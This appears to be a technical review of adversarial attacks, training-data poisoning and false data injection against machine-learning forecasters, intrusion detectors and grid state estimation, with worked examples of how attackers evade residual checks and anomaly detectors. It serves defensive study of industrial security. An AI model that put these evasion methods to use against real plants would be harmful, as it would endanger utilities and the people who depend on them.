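Noise is the ordinary scatter in measurements, such as a level reading that varies by a few millimetres as the water ripples. It is unrelated to the model's weights, so its effects mostly cancel. For the same reason, training on noisy data gives little protection against adversarial changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to their training images, the error rate on adversarial images stayed between 86% and 91%.

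Sensors also fail. A float may stick, and the reported level then stays at 2.10 m while the tank drains. The error can be far larger than an adversarial change, but nobody chose it to mislead the model, and a second gauge or a comparison with the pump's running time will usually reveal it.

With drift, the readings are correct but the model is out of date. If a new housing estate doubles water use at night, a leak detector trained on last year's readings may report a leak every night.

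Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. Suppose someone edits the historian so that a month of slow leakage appears as normal operation. At the next retraining, the detector learns to accept that leak, and the attacker doesn't need to alter the live readings. Vassilev and colleagues point out that operators often retrain attack detectors on recent plant data to keep up with drift, which gives an attacker the opportunity. NIST's broader definition also covers altering the model's weights directly.

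Training data can also be corrupted by accident. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists missing labels, misaligned time windows and careless merging of exported files as ways that attack records can get mixed in with normal ones. The detector then learns to treat the attack as normal, just as it would if someone had corrupted the data deliberately.

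Gross data falsification gives a false picture of the plant. An attacker who wants a tank to overflow might replay yesterday's level readings while the water rises, and an engineer who studied those readings would also conclude that the tank was fine. *PIA* (2026) describes attackers who replay or offset readings while keeping each one within its normal range. An adversarial change leaves the readings close enough to the truth for an engineer to reach the right conclusion, and only the model gets it wrong. Energy researchers often call both "false data injection", as Kortmann and Cramer note, so it helps to check which one a paper tested.

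### Why "too small to see" doesn't work in a plant

Most early research dealt with images, and its usual S lets each pixel change by at most a small amount ε. This limit is a rough stand-in for changes a person wouldn't notice, and it is a doubtful rule even for images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real situations in which an attacker needs an invisible change and found no convincing one. For instance, people who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, and their viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

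The rule makes even less sense in a control room, because operators receive only the altered readings and never have the originals to compare them with. A conflict with other readings, with physics or with an alarm limit can expose a change, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it will cause such a conflict.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with three current meters, where the first measures a line that splits into the other two. If the branches carry 60 and 40 amperes, the first meter must read 100. Changing only the 60 to 61 makes the sum wrong, so an accurate check will reject the data. A larger change, from 60 to 70 and from 100 to 110, keeps the sum correct. If an attacker controls r readings that must satisfy k independent linear equations exactly, the attacker can choose only r − k of the changes freely, which is two if the attacker controls all three meters in this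 example.

In Kortmann and Cramer's simulated attacks, the search sometimes added a little solar output at night. They removed this output because it would have given the attack away immediately.

Five things determine S in a plant:

- which channels the attacker can reach. An intruder on one radio link can't alter, or even read, the meters on another.
- how far a reading can move before it disagrees with a backup instrument by more than their normal tolerance.
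- the physics of the process, such as the balance between the water that enters a tank and the water that leaves it.
- timing. The attacker has to work out the change before the next reading is due.
- the alarms and data checks that are already in place.

Nishad and colleagues write such limits as g(x + d) ≤ b, where each line of g is one condition on the altered readings. This form covers sums as well as ratios and other non-linear relations. They can also learn the conditions from past data, which helps when no one has written down the physics, but a relation learned from summer records may not hold in winter.

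### The allowed set for one tank

Consider a tank that reports three readings every minute: its level h in millimetres, its inflow q in cubic metres per minute, and its pump state u, which is 1 when the pump is emptying the tank and 0 when it is off. The tank has a floor area of 100 m², so each cubic metre of water changes the level by 10 mm. The pump removes 3 m³ per minute. The level should therefore follow

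h(t+1) − h(t) = 10 × (q(t) − 3u(t))

With an inflow of 2 m³ per minute, the level rises by 20 mm a minute when the pump is off and falls by 10 mm a minute when it is on. The company already has a check that raises an alarm if the reported level departs from this equation by more than 3 mm in a minute.

Suppose an intruder has access to the level and inflow signals. The change d consists of a(t), added to the level, b(t), added to the inflow, and c(t), added to the pump state. If the true readings follow the equation exactly, S contains every d that meets these conditions in every minute:

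| Limit | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | c(t) = 0 | The pump state arrives over separate wiring |
| Tolerance | a(t) between −10 and 10 mm; b(t) between −0.04 and 0.04 m³ per minute | A larger disagreement with the backup instruments would bring a technician |
| Physics | a(t+1) − a(t) − 10b(t) between −3 and 3 mm | The check on the level equation |
| Timing | a(t) = b(t) = 0 before the intruder gains access | The company has already stored the earlier readings |
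| Alarms | h(t) + a(t) between 500 and 3,500 mm | The low-level and high-level alarms |

The intruder also has to choose each a(t) and b(t) within the minute, without knowing later readings. This limits how the intruder can choose d but doesn't change which d are possible, so a test that lets the intruder see the whole day in advance is stricter than reality.

The conditions interact. The tolerance allows a level error of 10 mm, but the physics check raises an alarm if the intruder adds it all at once. The intruder can add 3 mm in the first minute and 3.4 mm in each minute after that, because raising the reported inflow by 0.04 accounts for another 0.4 mm. Reaching the full 10 mm takes four minutes.

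Access to the pump signal wouldn't help the intruder much. Reporting that the pump is on when it is off shifts the expected level change by 30 mm. Moving the reported level from one end of its tolerance to the other hides 20 mm of this, the inflow hides 0.4 mm, and the check ignores 3 mm, which leaves 6.6 mm unexplained.

A 10 mm error in one tank's reading hardly matters to an operator. But if a leak detector combines small discrepancies from 50 tanks, an attacker who can alter many of the readings can align the errors so that they add up, as in the linear example.

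S can grow without any change to the model. If the company sends the backup level gauge away for repair, the 10 mm limit disappears and the intruder can move the reported level by about 200 mm an hour until it reaches an alarm limit. Testers therefore have to record which instruments and checks they assumed were in place, and repeat the test if any of those change.

The physics condition also depends on how completely the process is metered. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attacks on unmetered stages of a process can escape such checks entirely. If this tank had an unmetered overflow pipe, the company might have to loosen its 3 mm limit to avoid false alarms. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), nobody has measured how much a conservation law shrinks the set of possible attacks, so a utility must work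 out S for its own plant.

### A threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can know, read and alter. NIST's taxonomy classifies attackers by their knowledge, capabilities and goal, and by whether they act during training or after deployment.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, though they may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might, for example, know what the inputs are and have similar data.

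Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the source code and the "testing data"; query access; and "label limit". "Testing data" includes the live readings that a model receives in use. "Label limit" is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training records but not their labels.

An attacker's goal is to make the output wrong (an integrity violation), make the model useless or unavailable (an availability breakdown), or extract information about the model or its data (a privacy compromise). The table applies these terms to the water company.

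| Attacker | Knowledge | Access | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester working with the vendor | White-box | Live level and inflow readings, within S | Integrity: no alarm during a leak |
| Intruder on the radio link to one tank | Grey-box: has similar data but not the weights | That tank's live readings, within S | Integrity: no alarm during a leak |
| Rival customer of a cloud forecasting service | Black-box | Queries | Privacy: a copy of the model |
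| Saboteur with an account on the same service | Black-box | Queries that take unusually long to process | Availability: forecasts arrive too late to use |
| Contractor who prepares training records | Grey-box: knows the inputs and their format | Training records, but not their labels | Integrity: the detector learns to ignore one kind of leak |
| Employee of the vendor | White-box | Weights and source code | Integrity: a wrong output whenever a chosen pattern appears |

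The tester in the first row knows far more than most intruders would. NIST studies white-box attacks because they show the worst case. If a thorough white-box search finds no harmful change within S, an intruder with the same S and less knowledge is unlikely to find one. A failed attack with a substitute is much weaker evidence, because the substitute may have been a poor copy.

S does not limit the contractor or the vendor's employee, who act before the detector goes into service. A test of small changes to normal readings might never include the employee's pattern, so the company also has to know where its training records and weights came from and who could have altered them.

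## What attacks on grid and plant models have shown in experiments

Researchers have attacked models that forecast load, wind and prices, intrusion detectors for water plants, and a few other models that utilities might use. Nearly all of these experiments used recorded or simulated data, and many gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. The results vary widely. In one study, changing the input wind speeds by half a metre per second barely affected one forecasting model but made another useless.

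### Forecasts and the schedules built on them

Kortmann and Cramer measured how far their attacks distort electricity price forecasts and how much the distorted forecasts cost a plant. Their forecaster, a neural network with 374,000 parameters, predicts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market. Its inputs are the previous day's prices and forecasts of load, wind and solar output. A second program then schedules a plant that makes and stores extra product when electricity is cheap and slows down when it is expensive. The attacker knows the forecaster's weights and can alter all of its inputs.

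The untargeted attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the attack that aims for an upside-down price curve. The upside-down curve still cost the plant much more. The untargeted attack tends to move the whole day's prices up or down together, which hardly matters to a plant that has to make a fixed amount each day. Let pₜ be the price in hour t and xₜ the plant's consumption. Adding the same error c to every price changes the forecast cost to

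Σ(pₜ + c)xₜ = Σpₜxₜ + cΣxₜ

In the basic plant model, Σxₜ is the same for every schedule, so adding a constant to every hour's forecast price leaves the cheapest schedule the cheapest. Inverting the price curve changes which hours look cheap, and so changes the schedule. A tester who measured only forecast error would have wrongly ranked the constant shift as the more harmful attack.

Kortmann and Cramer measure changes in standard deviations of each input, and judge that a person might not notice changes of up to 0.1. The table shows what the upside-down attack did to four simulated electrolysis plants in November 2024.

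| Plant | Saving from flexible operation, no attack | Extra cost, changes up to 0.1 | Extra cost, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Every plant kept more than 90% of its savings under the smaller changes, but under the larger ones the aluminium plant would have done better running steadily regardless of price. In a separate test on an illustrative plant, the largest attack eliminated the savings in winter months but not in summer, when solar output gives the price curve a shape that was hard for the attack to invert.

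These results are fairly reassuring, but the researchers set the 0.1 limit by eye from plots and didn't test whether operators or an automatic check would notice the changes. They also expect that an attacker who designed the target around the plant's schedule could do more damage than their simple inversion did.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on two models, one of which did much worse than the other. The first is an LSTM, a network that reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward. It forecasts the output of a single wind farm from the farm's recent output and a short series of predicted wind speeds, and the researchers trained one for each of ten farms. The second is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. It forecasts wind power for all of Germany from weather maps.

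The attacker again knew the weights, and could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. For a common type of turbine, such a change should never alter the true output by more than 10% of its rated power. The average error of the wind farm models rose from 12.90% to 15.30% of installed capacity. The error of the model for Germany rose from 5.24% to 46.18%, or about 30 of the 63.9 gigawatts of wind power the country had in 2021.

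Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Even the worst of 100 random tries left the German model's error at 5.22%. This fits the weighted sum in the previous section. The German model takes in five maps of 100 by 85 points for each hour it forecasts, or 42,500 wind speeds, so an attacker has many small changes to align. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

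The attacker could also make the German forecast follow almost any curve, including a zigzag. The wind farm model was harder to manipulate. In the example shown, its forecast closely followed the attacker's curve only when the permitted change was twenty times larger, roughly 10 metres per second, and the altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the forecast. To make this model predict more power, the attacker had to report more wind, which is how a sound model should behave.

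To compare such attacks, Heinrich and colleagues propose a score between 0 (very vulnerable) and 1 (very robust). One half of it measures the accuracy that survives:

exp(1 − error under attack / normal error), with a maximum of 1

The other half falls towards 0 as the forecast approaches the attacker's target, and the total score is the harmonic mean of the two halves. A drawback of the first half is that it compares each model with its own normal error. If an attack adds five percentage points to the error of both models, the wind farm model gets 0.68 and the German model only 0.39, because the German model was more accurate to begin with. A grid operator would also want to see the error in megawatts.

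The German result may overstate the practical risk for two reasons. A forecast that is wrong by 30 gigawatts would soon draw attention, so a careful attacker would aim for a smaller error. The attack could also adjust each point on the map independently, so the altered map might not look like real weather. A second forecast from another supplier might reveal the change.

Work on this problem in power systems goes back to *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018). The attacker didn't know the target model and used a substitute model to design the attack. The target model predicted the load of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle. The attacker changed a tenth of the inputs, which moved the temperature setpoints by 0.35% on average and the recorded occupancy by 2.44%. The forecast error rose from 5.29% to 25.90%. Larger changes, including 12.36%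 in occupancy, raised the error to 55.37%. The attacker trained the substitute on the same kind of records as the target model, and an outsider may not be able to get such records.

Their second test is less clear. A classifier sorted voltage signals into normal ones and three kinds of disturbance, with 97.5% accuracy on unaltered signals. According to the introduction, the attack made it misclassify over 70% of the altered signals, but in the results section it still classified 67.5% correctly (a 32.5% error rate) after the attacker had changed 40% of each signal's entries. The lower error rate is safer to quote because it comes with the settings that produced it.

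### Intrusion detectors in water and process plants

Many intrusion detectors for plants learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when the data depart from it. The main measure of their performance here is recall, the share of attacks they catch.

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, *Baiting AI*, on a physical rig they built to mix liquids under the control of a Siemens PLC. Their attacker uses reinforcement learning to find slight disturbances to the timing of the process that the rig's five neural-network detectors miss. These disturbances lower the quality of the product and wear out the actuators. The detectors' recall fell by 17–28% when the attacker had no knowledge of the detector, by 29–69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge.

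The range shows how much the result depends on the assumed attacker. The 99.95% figure applies to an intruder who has a copy of the detector. Pasikhani and colleagues also left out detectors that check fixed physical relations, so the result is weak evidence about a plant that has both kinds. They expect the attack to carry over best to blending, dosing and filtration, where stored product and ordinary variation can hide small delays.

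In that experiment the attacker interfered with the process itself. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied an intruder who has already disturbed a water network and now alters sensor readings to hide it. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild them. If the n readings are xᵢ and the rebuilt values are x̂ᵢ, the detector raises an alarm when

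(1/n) Σ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

exceeds a threshold. The network has only learned to rebuild normal combinations of readings, so strange combinations give a large error.

Replaying old, normal readings failed to hide the attack unless the intruder controlled at least 95% of the readings. If the intruder replays the level of one tank while the other sensors give current readings, the combination is not in the network's training data, and the number of alarms goes up.

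Calculated changes needed far less access. On WADI, a dataset from a water distribution system with 82 sensors, altering the readings of four sensors cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. Another version of the attack needs neither the detector's weights nor any queries to it. The intruder listens to normal traffic and trains an autoencoder that turns suspicious readings into normal-looking ones within milliseconds. This version also worked against LSTM and convolutional detectors. The researchers ran their attacks in real time on an industrial testbed.

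How easily a real intruder could do this depends on which sensors the intruder can reach. Erba and colleagues distinguish an intruder who can pick the most useful sensors anywhere in the system, which they call a best case for the attacker, from one who gets only the sensors connected to a single compromised controller. The attack gets weaker as the intruder controls fewer sensors. Authenticating every sensor signal would stop attacks made over the network, though it has drawbacks, and an intruder on the detector's own computer could still alter the data after they arrive.

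Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, attacked an LSTM detector trained on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a dataset from a scaled-down treatment plant. According to Ozbek and colleagues' summary, the attack worked even when the intruder controlled only some of the variables. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, tested detectors that learn from labelled examples of attacks. Using data from a power system, they also found that small changes to the data weakened the detectors. Few utilities have the examples of past attacks that such detectors need.

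### Contaminated training data

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues used SWaT to test how well eleven detectors withstood poisoning of their training data. They added attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training data, choosing them either at random or for their closeness to the average normal record. In a third test, they instead added noise to existing normal records. For detectors trained on all the data, 1% meant adding about 2,800 attack records to about 277,000 normal ones.

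They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives each detector's F1 after training on clean data and its largest loss in any of the twelve tests.

| Detector | How it judges a record | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence of 30 records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
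| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density of training records nearby | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based (ABOD) | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbour (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
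| PCA | Distance from the main linear patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based (HBOS) | Rarity of each reading taken alone | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based (CBLOF) | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits that isolate the record | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |

At the lowest contamination level, with 1% of randomly chosen attack records, F1 fell sharply for four of the five detectors that did best on clean data, to about 0.44 for the LSTM autoencoder, 0.40 for LOF, 0.34 for KNN and 0.31 for ABOD. The last three compare a new record with its closest neighbours in the training data, so if those neighbours include a few records from an attack, later records from a similar attack look normal. PCA, the SVM, the histogram method and the isolation forest summarise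 the training data as a whole, and a few stray records barely change the summary.

Records close to the normal average did less harm at low levels, but at 10% they severely degraded some of the neighbour-based detectors. Noise made little difference at the one strength tested.

After training on clean data, the four stable detectors miss between 29% and 42% of attack records, while LOF misses 14%. A utility that can vouch for its training data might therefore reasonably prefer LOF. If it can't, PCA is the safer of the two, because its worst F1 was about 0.77, against 0.22 for LOF.

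The way the study divided its data may exaggerate the collapse. For ten of the detectors, it assigned records to the training and test sets at random. The injected records therefore probably came from the same attack episodes as the test records, sometimes moments apart, and the training data might not contain records so similar to a new kind of attack. Ozbek and colleagues kept the injected records separate from the test records for these ten, but don't claim this for the LSTM autoencoder, which followed a different procedure. PCA's stability applies to carelessly mixed data, not to poison designed to distort it. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and others, outside industrial control, that did distort PCA-based detectors.

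*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a study of deliberate poisoning, had more reassuring results. It tested whether an attacker could gradually train autoencoders that keep retraining on incoming SWaT data to accept an attack. Of the ten suitable attacks in the dataset, most pushed a reading far above anything in the training data, and poisoning couldn't make the detector accept values that extreme. It succeeded only for much milder versions. For three attacks, giving the model data from two more related sensors prevented poisoning completely.

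The two studies are consistent because an attacker who has to shift a detector step by step through live data faces a harder task than one who can insert finished attack records into an archive. The historian export and the labelling of past incidents are therefore at least as important for a utility to protect as the live data feed.

### Learned controllers

There is much less evidence on models that choose control actions. An attacker has more ways to exploit a controller trained by reinforcement learning than a detector, because each action affects the readings the controller receives next. Some of the attacks that Pasikhani and colleagues review alter the inputs only when the controller strongly prefers one action. Others lead it towards a harmful state over several steps. But in the grid studies they review, and in their own experiment, the attacker is the one using reinforcement learning.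 The grid studies also ran entirely in simulation.

A related model advises on load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) simulates an intruder who feeds signals from one part of a small test grid into another until the voltages swing out of control. The model reads ten seconds of data and predicts, for each load, whether disconnecting it would stabilize the grid or make the instability worse. The prediction can go to an operator or to another program that acts on it.

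In two simulated attacks on the same point of the grid, disconnecting the same load stopped one attack and aggravated the other. Tackett and colleagues' model, which predicts whether a disconnection is safe, reached an overall F1 of 0.92. Of the disconnections it classified as safe, 95% were safe, but it identified only 68% of all the safe ones. They set it up to be cautious because a disconnection wrongly classified as safe could spread the outage.

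The model scored 0.92 when it read the simulator's own values, with no falsified measurements. Under the threat model, however, the intruder has compromised at least two points in the grid and the operator does not know which. Such an intruder might well be able to falsify some of the model's inputs too. The score therefore shows that the adviser can recognise a certain kind of attack on the grid, but not how it would perform under an attack on itself. Before letting a learned controller act, an owner would have to test this in a simulator of the actual plant.

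### What the test data leave out

Many of these studies use data from SWaT, a small six-stage version of a real water treatment plant. Researchers recorded it for eleven days, seven of normal operation and four during which they ran 36 attacks. The recording includes no change of season and few of the repairs and sensor replacements that a plant sees in a year, so a detector can score well on this data and still raise constant false alarms by the following winter.

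Many of the attacks are also crude. In most of those that *Can't Boil This Frog* examines, a reading goes far beyond its normal maximum, and an ordinary alarm limit might catch that. A high score on SWaT is therefore weak evidence that a learned detector adds anything to such limits.

Attacks are also far too common in the data, making up 12% of the records in the set that Ozbek and colleagues used. The ABOD detector's clean scores imply a precision of about 97%, but also a false alarm on about 0.4% of normal records. A plant that checks one record per second and is not under attack would get about 340 false alarms a day. Many would come in bursts, so operators would see fewer separate events, but the operators might still stop paying attention.

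Ozbek and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the ranking of detectors can change with the choice of metric, settings and test procedure. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in F1, like those between the top four detectors in the table, therefore aren't a good reason to buy one over another.

The other experiments have different weaknesses. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked on the WADI dataset missed about a third of attack records even before they manipulated the data. Chen, Tan and Deka used a simulated office building and trained their voltage classifier on only 600 signals. The wind and price studies used real weather and market data, but their weakness is the access they assume the attacker has.

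### Would an attacker bother?

Someone who can alter sensor data in a control system can often do harm more simply than by deceiving a model. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) singles out the real attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016, which are known for intruders operating breakers. An attacker may not need to enter the utility at all. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) cites an estimate that malware on more than 2.5 million devices could knock the European grid out of synchronisation by changing how much power they draw.

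The rewards can also be small. The attack that Kortmann and Cramer consider hard to notice added €40,900, or about 0.6%, to the hydrogen plant's monthly electricity bill of €7.3 million. None of that money goes to the attacker, who would probably make more from ransomware.

This objection is convincing for an attacker who already controls the breakers and wants an immediate blackout, but weaker for one with less access. Heinrich and colleagues note that wind forecasts often rely on public weather data, which an attacker could corrupt at the source. Altering the forecast may be the only way for someone who can't open a breaker to affect the grid, and the German wind model shows that the effect could be large.

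Concealment is also valuable to an attacker in its own right. The Stuxnet malware slowed down nuclear centrifuges and, as Erba and colleagues recount, reported false sensor readings so that nobody would notice. Stuxnet didn't need gradients to do this, but Erba and colleagues found in their own experiment that simple replay is much harder against a learned detector that compares all the sensors with each other. If a plant has such a detector, an intruder who wants to stay hidden for months has a reason to calculate the false readings carefully.

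Shared models could make attacks easier. If a vendor sells the same detector to fifty utilities, an attacker can obtain one copy and search it for weaknesses without sending a suspicious query to any of them. The successful attacks using substitute models make this plausible. However, none of the experiments above tried the same change at several sites, and differences in equipment, thresholds and local retraining could stop it from working.

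No adversarial input attack on a learned model in a working grid or plant appears to have been publicly confirmed. Because many ordinary intrusions are on record, this absence is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but a successful one could easily be mistaken for a poor forecast or an undetected fault. On present evidence, the most credible threat is deceiving a detector to hide another attack, followed by tampering with outside data to distort forecasts. Contaminated training data deserve attention even if both of these threats seem unlikely, because contamination can also happen by accident.

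## Why consistent data can still be false

One way to detect altered readings is to check whether they agree with each other. Grid operators did this long before they had learned models to protect, and it catches most ordinary faults. But someone who knows how the check works can alter the readings so that they still pass. Checks on learned components have the same weakness, and so does the test score a utility relies on when deciding whether to install a model.

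### State estimation and the residual test

The state of a grid is the set of voltages at its substations, including their phase angles (the timing of each voltage wave relative to the others). Once operators know the state, they can calculate every flow on every line. They can't measure all of it directly, so a program works it out from meters that record the power on lines and at substations. In a simplified linear version of the physics, which engineers call the DC model, the readings obey

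z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the meters' errors. H is a table with m rows and n columns, and each entry gives the change in one reading when one state variable rises by one unit. H depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. Since m is larger than n, there are more readings than the calculation needs, and the extra ones make a check possible.

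Least squares picks the estimate x̂ that minimises the sum of squared gaps between the actual readings and the readings that x̂ would produce. If all the meters are equally accurate, the answer is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

If some meters are more accurate than others, the program gives them more weight. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the meter readings and the values calculated from the estimate. The program raises an alarm if the residual's size ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a threshold τ. When the meter errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, ‖r‖²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so engineers can set τ for the false alarm rate they will accept. After an alarm, a common routine removes the meter with the largest residual (scaled to allow for its position in the network) and runs the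 estimate again.

### The 2009 result

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who alters several meters together can avoid this alarm completely. Let a be the list of changes to the readings, and suppose that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. These are exactly the changes that the readings would show if the state had really moved by c. The new estimate is

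(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate moves by c, and the residual stays the same in every entry. Lowering the threshold τ doesn't help, because any value that accepts the true readings also accepts the false ones.

Suppose two lines join two substations, and the state is a single number x, the difference in phase angle between the substations. The true value of x is 1. Line A carries a flow of x and has a meter at each end. Line B has half the reactance (roughly, half the opposition to alternating current), so it carries 2x, and it has one meter. This gives H = (1, 1, 2), and the estimate is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6. If each meter has a standard error of 0.03 and engineers accept a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 0.073 with three meters and 0.084 with four.

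| Changes to the readings | Readings | Estimate | Residual size | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| One meter on line A, by 0.1 | 1.1, 1, 2 | 1.017 | 0.091 | 78% |
| All three meters, by 0.1H | 1.1, 1.1, 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 5% |
| All three, with a fourth, trusted meter on line A | 1.1, 1.1, 2.2, 1 | 1.086 | 0.093 | 74% |

The readings, estimates and residuals in the table leave out ordinary meter error, but the last column includes it. Altering one meter barely moves the estimate and usually sets off the alarm. Altering all three moves the estimate by the full 0.1 and leaves the chance of an alarm at 5%, the same as with no attack.

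The trusted meter triggers the alarm again, with a residual of 0.086, while no other meter's residual exceeds 0.029. But a program that responds by removing the meter with the largest residual would discard the only reading that was not falsified, and the estimate would return to 1.1 with a residual of zero. Engineers therefore have to set the program to never remove the trusted meter.

To block every change of the form Hc, the utility needs enough protected meters to determine the whole state by themselves. Otherwise, some nonzero c leaves all the protected readings unchanged. One protected meter is enough in the example because n is 1, but in general the utility needs at least n protected meters in suitable places.

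In a longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) tested the attack in simulation on five standard grids. The largest has 300 substations or similar connection points and 1,122 meters, so full protection would require securing about 300 of them. An attacker who could choose any meters needed only four to shift the estimate in each grid, because most readings depend on a few neighbouring state variables. Setting one chosen variable to a chosen value typically took about ten meters, and always fewer than 40.

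An attacker may also have to accept an imperfect match and rely on the threshold's tolerance. In the example, raising only the meter reading on line B by 0.1 leaves a residual of 0.058, which usually passes, but the estimate moves by just 0.033.

The attack faces several practical difficulties, all of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker needs the current H, which changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance and which utilities normally keep inside the control centre. Many of the meters are in protected substations. On a large grid, the linear model is only an approximation, so meter changes calculated from it may have a limited effect. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may notice something odd.

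This result matters for learned components because many of them would use the estimated state as an input. A model that predicts whether the grid would survive a disturbance would receive 1.1 instead of 1, after the data had passed the control centre's quality check.

### Four kinds of agreement

A consistency check, such as the residual test, determines whether data agree with each other, with a physical model or with past data. Utilities also compare the outputs of two models. All of these checks detect some errors and miss others.

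Agreement between sensors rules out most faults that affect one sensor alone, such as a stuck float, but not causes that affect several at once. Coordinated tampering is one such cause, but two level gauges can also read 20 cm too high for months because a technician set both against the same wrong benchmark.

Checking data against physics rules out impossible values. Kortmann and Cramer removed such values, including negative load and wind output, from their altered inputs. The inputs could then pass a simple test and still mislead the price forecaster. Stricter tests can also miss false data, because the equations of a process usually have many solutions. A water balance holds equally well whether a tank's level is 2 m or 3 m, so physics alone can't show which level is real.

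Comparing new data with past data is a good way to notice values or patterns that a plant has never produced before. However, a replayed recording of last Tuesday's readings will pass this check because the pattern is normal, even if a tank is now overflowing. The check can also reject accurate readings, such as those from a record heatwave, so a program that discards unusual readings may discard the ones operators most need.

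When two models agree, a defect in just one of them, such as a damaged weights file or a programming mistake, becomes less likely. But two forecasters from different vendors will both be wrong if they buy temperatures from the same weather service and the service is wrong. Using different methods helps less than one might expect. Erba and Tippenhauer (2022), in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, found that attacks built for neural-network detectors also worked surprisingly well on other types. Their *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes attacks that completely evaded detectors based on diverse techniques.

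Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. In that case, the second detector adds cost without catching anything more. A utility can measure the overlap by counting the test records on which both detectors fail.

### Detectors that accepted impossible data

Learned detectors for plants are often claimed to check several kinds of consistency at once, because they train on real process data and should learn the physics from it. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested this on four published detectors, looking for three properties: spatial consistency (sens
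 readings fit each other at one moment), temporal consistency (each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones) and statistical consistency (readings have their usual average and spread).

Researchers took recordings of attacks on water systems and replaced the readings during each attack with crude fakes. One fake held every sensor at its average value. Another used random numbers with each sensor's usual average and spread, so a tank's level could jump from one moment to the next. A third replayed earlier data from normal operation. None required knowledge of the process. The table gives each detector's recall.

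| Detector | Original attack | Constant | Random | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of one sensor's signal over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules mined from sensor and actuator records | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Prediction of one sensor from its last 20 readings | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Classifier comparing three sensors now and 100 steps later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

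Three of the four detectors accepted data in which every sensor reading was frozen. The rule-based detector did so because many of its rules apply only after an event, such as a pump starting. Constant readings contain no events, so the detector stopped checking those rules and treated the plant as if it were at rest. It caught the fake random data mainly because the randomised actuator states triggered its rules. When Erba and Tippenhauer combined random sensor values with actuator states that were either constant or unknown to the detector, its recall fell to 0.05, since no rule covered an unknown state. The detector that predicts one sensor from its past readings caught the fake random data at full spread, but its recall fell below 0.01 when they halved the spread.

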